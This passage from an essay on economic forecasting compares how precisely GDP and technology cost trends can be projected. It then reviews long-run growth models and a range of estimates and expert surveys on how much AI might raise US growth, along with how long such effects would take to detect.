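The order changes if we forecast how large a quantity will be on a given date. Farmer and Lafond's error formula depends on the volatility of a series but not on its drift. For GDP, assuming a volatility of 2% and the same number of yearly changes as the transistor series, 37, the formula gives a forecast error with a standard deviation of 7% after ten years. Two standard deviations are about 15%.

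| Series | Range after ten years | The same range as years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor cost | Within a factor of 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Cost of DRAM memory | Within a factor of 15 | 6.0 |
| Real GDP | Within about 15% | 7.1 |
| Cost of solar panels | Within a factor of 3 | 10.8 |

The last column gives the range, in logarithms, divided by the drift. An economist can forecast the size of the economy in ten years far more accurately than an engineer can forecast the cost of a transistor. But the engineer can better predict when the cost will reach a given level, because even a large error in the cost amounts to only a few years of progress. A finance ministry estimating tax revenue needs to know how large the economy will be in a given year, while a company waiting for a computer to become affordable needs to predict a date, as does someone forecasting when developers will be able to pay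 for a training run of a given size.

The years since the 2008 recession provide a rough check on the GDP range. Advisor Perspectives, an investment website, calculates that real GDP in early 2026 was 12.7% below its pre-recession trend. After 18 years, the formula's lower limit is about 19% below the forecast, so the outcome was within the range. The shortfall equals almost seven years of growth at 2%. The website chose the trend line, and a line with a different starting year would give a different gap.

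### A century and a half of steady growth

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for roughly 150 years, as Tom Davidson notes in a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Over 150 years, that rate raises income almost 20-fold. The trend lasted through the Great Depression, two world wars and the arrival of electricity and computers. None of the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied has a record nearly as long.

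This record counts against the claim that technology trends are more reliable. A growth rate can vary widely from year to year and still stay close to the same average for generations, whereas clock speeds grew smoothly until they stopped growing. GDP also has an advantage over any single technology because it adds up the value of thousands of products, so when one industry stops improving, another may take over.

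But the noise also makes it hard to know how constant the rate has been. With a volatility of 2%, the average over 50 years has a standard error of 0.28 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.4 points. If growth fell from 2.4% in one half-century to 1.6% in the next, a drop of a third, the change would only just reach two standard errors. Davidson thinks recent data, if anything, suggest a slowdown.

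### World output and growth without limit

Over a much longer period, growth has accelerated. The annual growth rate of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a simple curve to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. The growth rate rises with output in his curve, which reaches infinity by 2047 when extended.

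Output can become infinite by a fixed date because each doubling of the growth rate takes half as long as the one before. In Roodman's fit, the growth rate doubles roughly every time output rises 3.5-fold. Starting from 3% a year, it would reach 6% after 30 years, 12% after another 15 and 24% after another seven and a half. Because the intervals keep halving, their total never exceeds 60 years, however many doublings there are.

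The predicted date of infinite output is very sensitive to the starting growth rate. Roodman's curve put growth in 2020 at about 7%, which leads to infinite output about 26 years later. World output was growing at roughly 3% a year before the pandemic, and starting from that rate moves the date to about 2080. The curve had already overpredicted growth for decades because it bases growth on the size of the economy and does not account for the economy's recent growth rate.

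For near-term forecasts, Davidson gives more weight to the steady 2% growth trend because its data are more recent and accurate. For longer forecasts, he gives more weight to the accelerating trend because it comes from a much longer record. Based on these two trends alone, he would not rule out "explosive growth" (above 30% a year) by 2100, but he would not confidently expect it either.

Davidson then looks for the causes of each trend. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That feedback loop broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating soon afterwards. Extrapolating Roodman's curve assumes the loop still works, so Davidson doesn't consider the curve a reliable guide unless something restores the loop.

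Constant growth also needs an explanation, because most economic models that explain technological progress produce it only if one parameter has an exact value. If the value is slightly higher, growth accelerates without limit, and if it is slightly lower, growth fades away. Davidson thinks, with a probability of about 75%, that growth has been steady because the number of researchers grew exponentially while ideas kept getting harder to find, as happened with computer chips. The United Nations expects population growth to slow this century, which would probably slow growth in the number of researchers too. If Davidson is right, growth in income per person should then fall below 2%, so extrapolating the steady trend would eventually mislead forecasters as well.

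AI could restore the old feedback loop if it can replace human workers in both production and research. More output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Davidson therefore considers explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. He also considers stagnation highly plausible. The experts in a survey he cites were much more confident in the steady trend. All of them thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average below 5% a year until 2100. The survey showed them growth rates only since 1900 and didn't mention how AI might speed up growth.

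### AI's effect on GDP

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a draft survey, collects 14 estimates of AI's effect on yearly growth. The lowest, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, is 0.07 percentage points. He assumes that AI can help with 20% of tasks and that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With labour savings of 27% on each automated task, productivity would rise by at most 0.71% over the decade.

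At the other extreme, a model from Epoch AI, in which AI automates most of the economy, predicts growth of 30% a year by 2035. Its lead developer, Ege Erdil, does not personally expect growth that fast in the United States within ten years.

The detection formula shows how long each effect would take to stand out in GDP, assuming a volatility of 2% and a known earlier growth rate:

| Estimate | Added growth per year | Years to detect |
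|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | About 3,300 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 points | About 710 |
| OECD, upper estimate from 2024 | 0.6 points | 44 |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points | 7 |

Acemoglu's estimate covers only ten years, so GDP alone could never confirm it. It is also smaller than the BEA's average upward revision to yearly growth. Goldman Sachs's estimated effect would raise GDP by about 16% over a decade, just outside the range for a ten-year forecast. Even if growth clearly sped up, we could not tell from the GDP figures whether AI was responsible.

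The 4.3% growth in the third quarter of 2026 is therefore very weak evidence about AI. If yearly growth has a volatility of 2 points, quarterly growth at annual rates has a volatility of about 4 points, so a reading 2.3 points above a 2% trend is within normal variation. The economy had grown just as fast in the same quarter of 2025, and growth in the next quarter was 0.5%.

In Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the researchers asked economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast average US growth. The respondents also made forecasts for a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. These are the median forecasts:

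| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI professionals | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years, so the general forecasts are almost pure extrapolation. They are still slightly higher than those of most government and private forecasters, who expect about 2% for 2025 to 2029. On average, the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but only 14% to the rapid scenario. They attributed their modest growth forecasts mainly to the slow spread of new technologies, with electricity, cars and personal computers as examples. They also cited an ageing population, lower immigration and shortages of energy and chips. Even the growth they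 forecast in the rapid scenario has a precedent, since US growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, when the population was growing faster.

The respondents disagreed considerably about growth in the rapid scenario. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' probability distributions for 2045 to 2049, the result gave a 10% chance of growth of at least 8.4% a year. They also found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Even a perfect extrapolation of benchmark scores or METR's time horizon would therefore leave most of the economic question unanswered.

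It will take a long time to settle that question with GDP data. A five-year average has a standard error of about 0.9 points, which is larger than the gap between the economists' general and rapid forecasts for 2025 to 2029, so average growth of 3% would fit both. The economy would be 25% larger in 2050 under their rapid scenario than under their general forecast, but the error formula gives a range of about 30% for a forecast that far ahead. The AI professionals' rapid forecast would be easier to recognise, because growth of 5.3% instead of 3.0% would pass the two-standard-error threshold in about three years.
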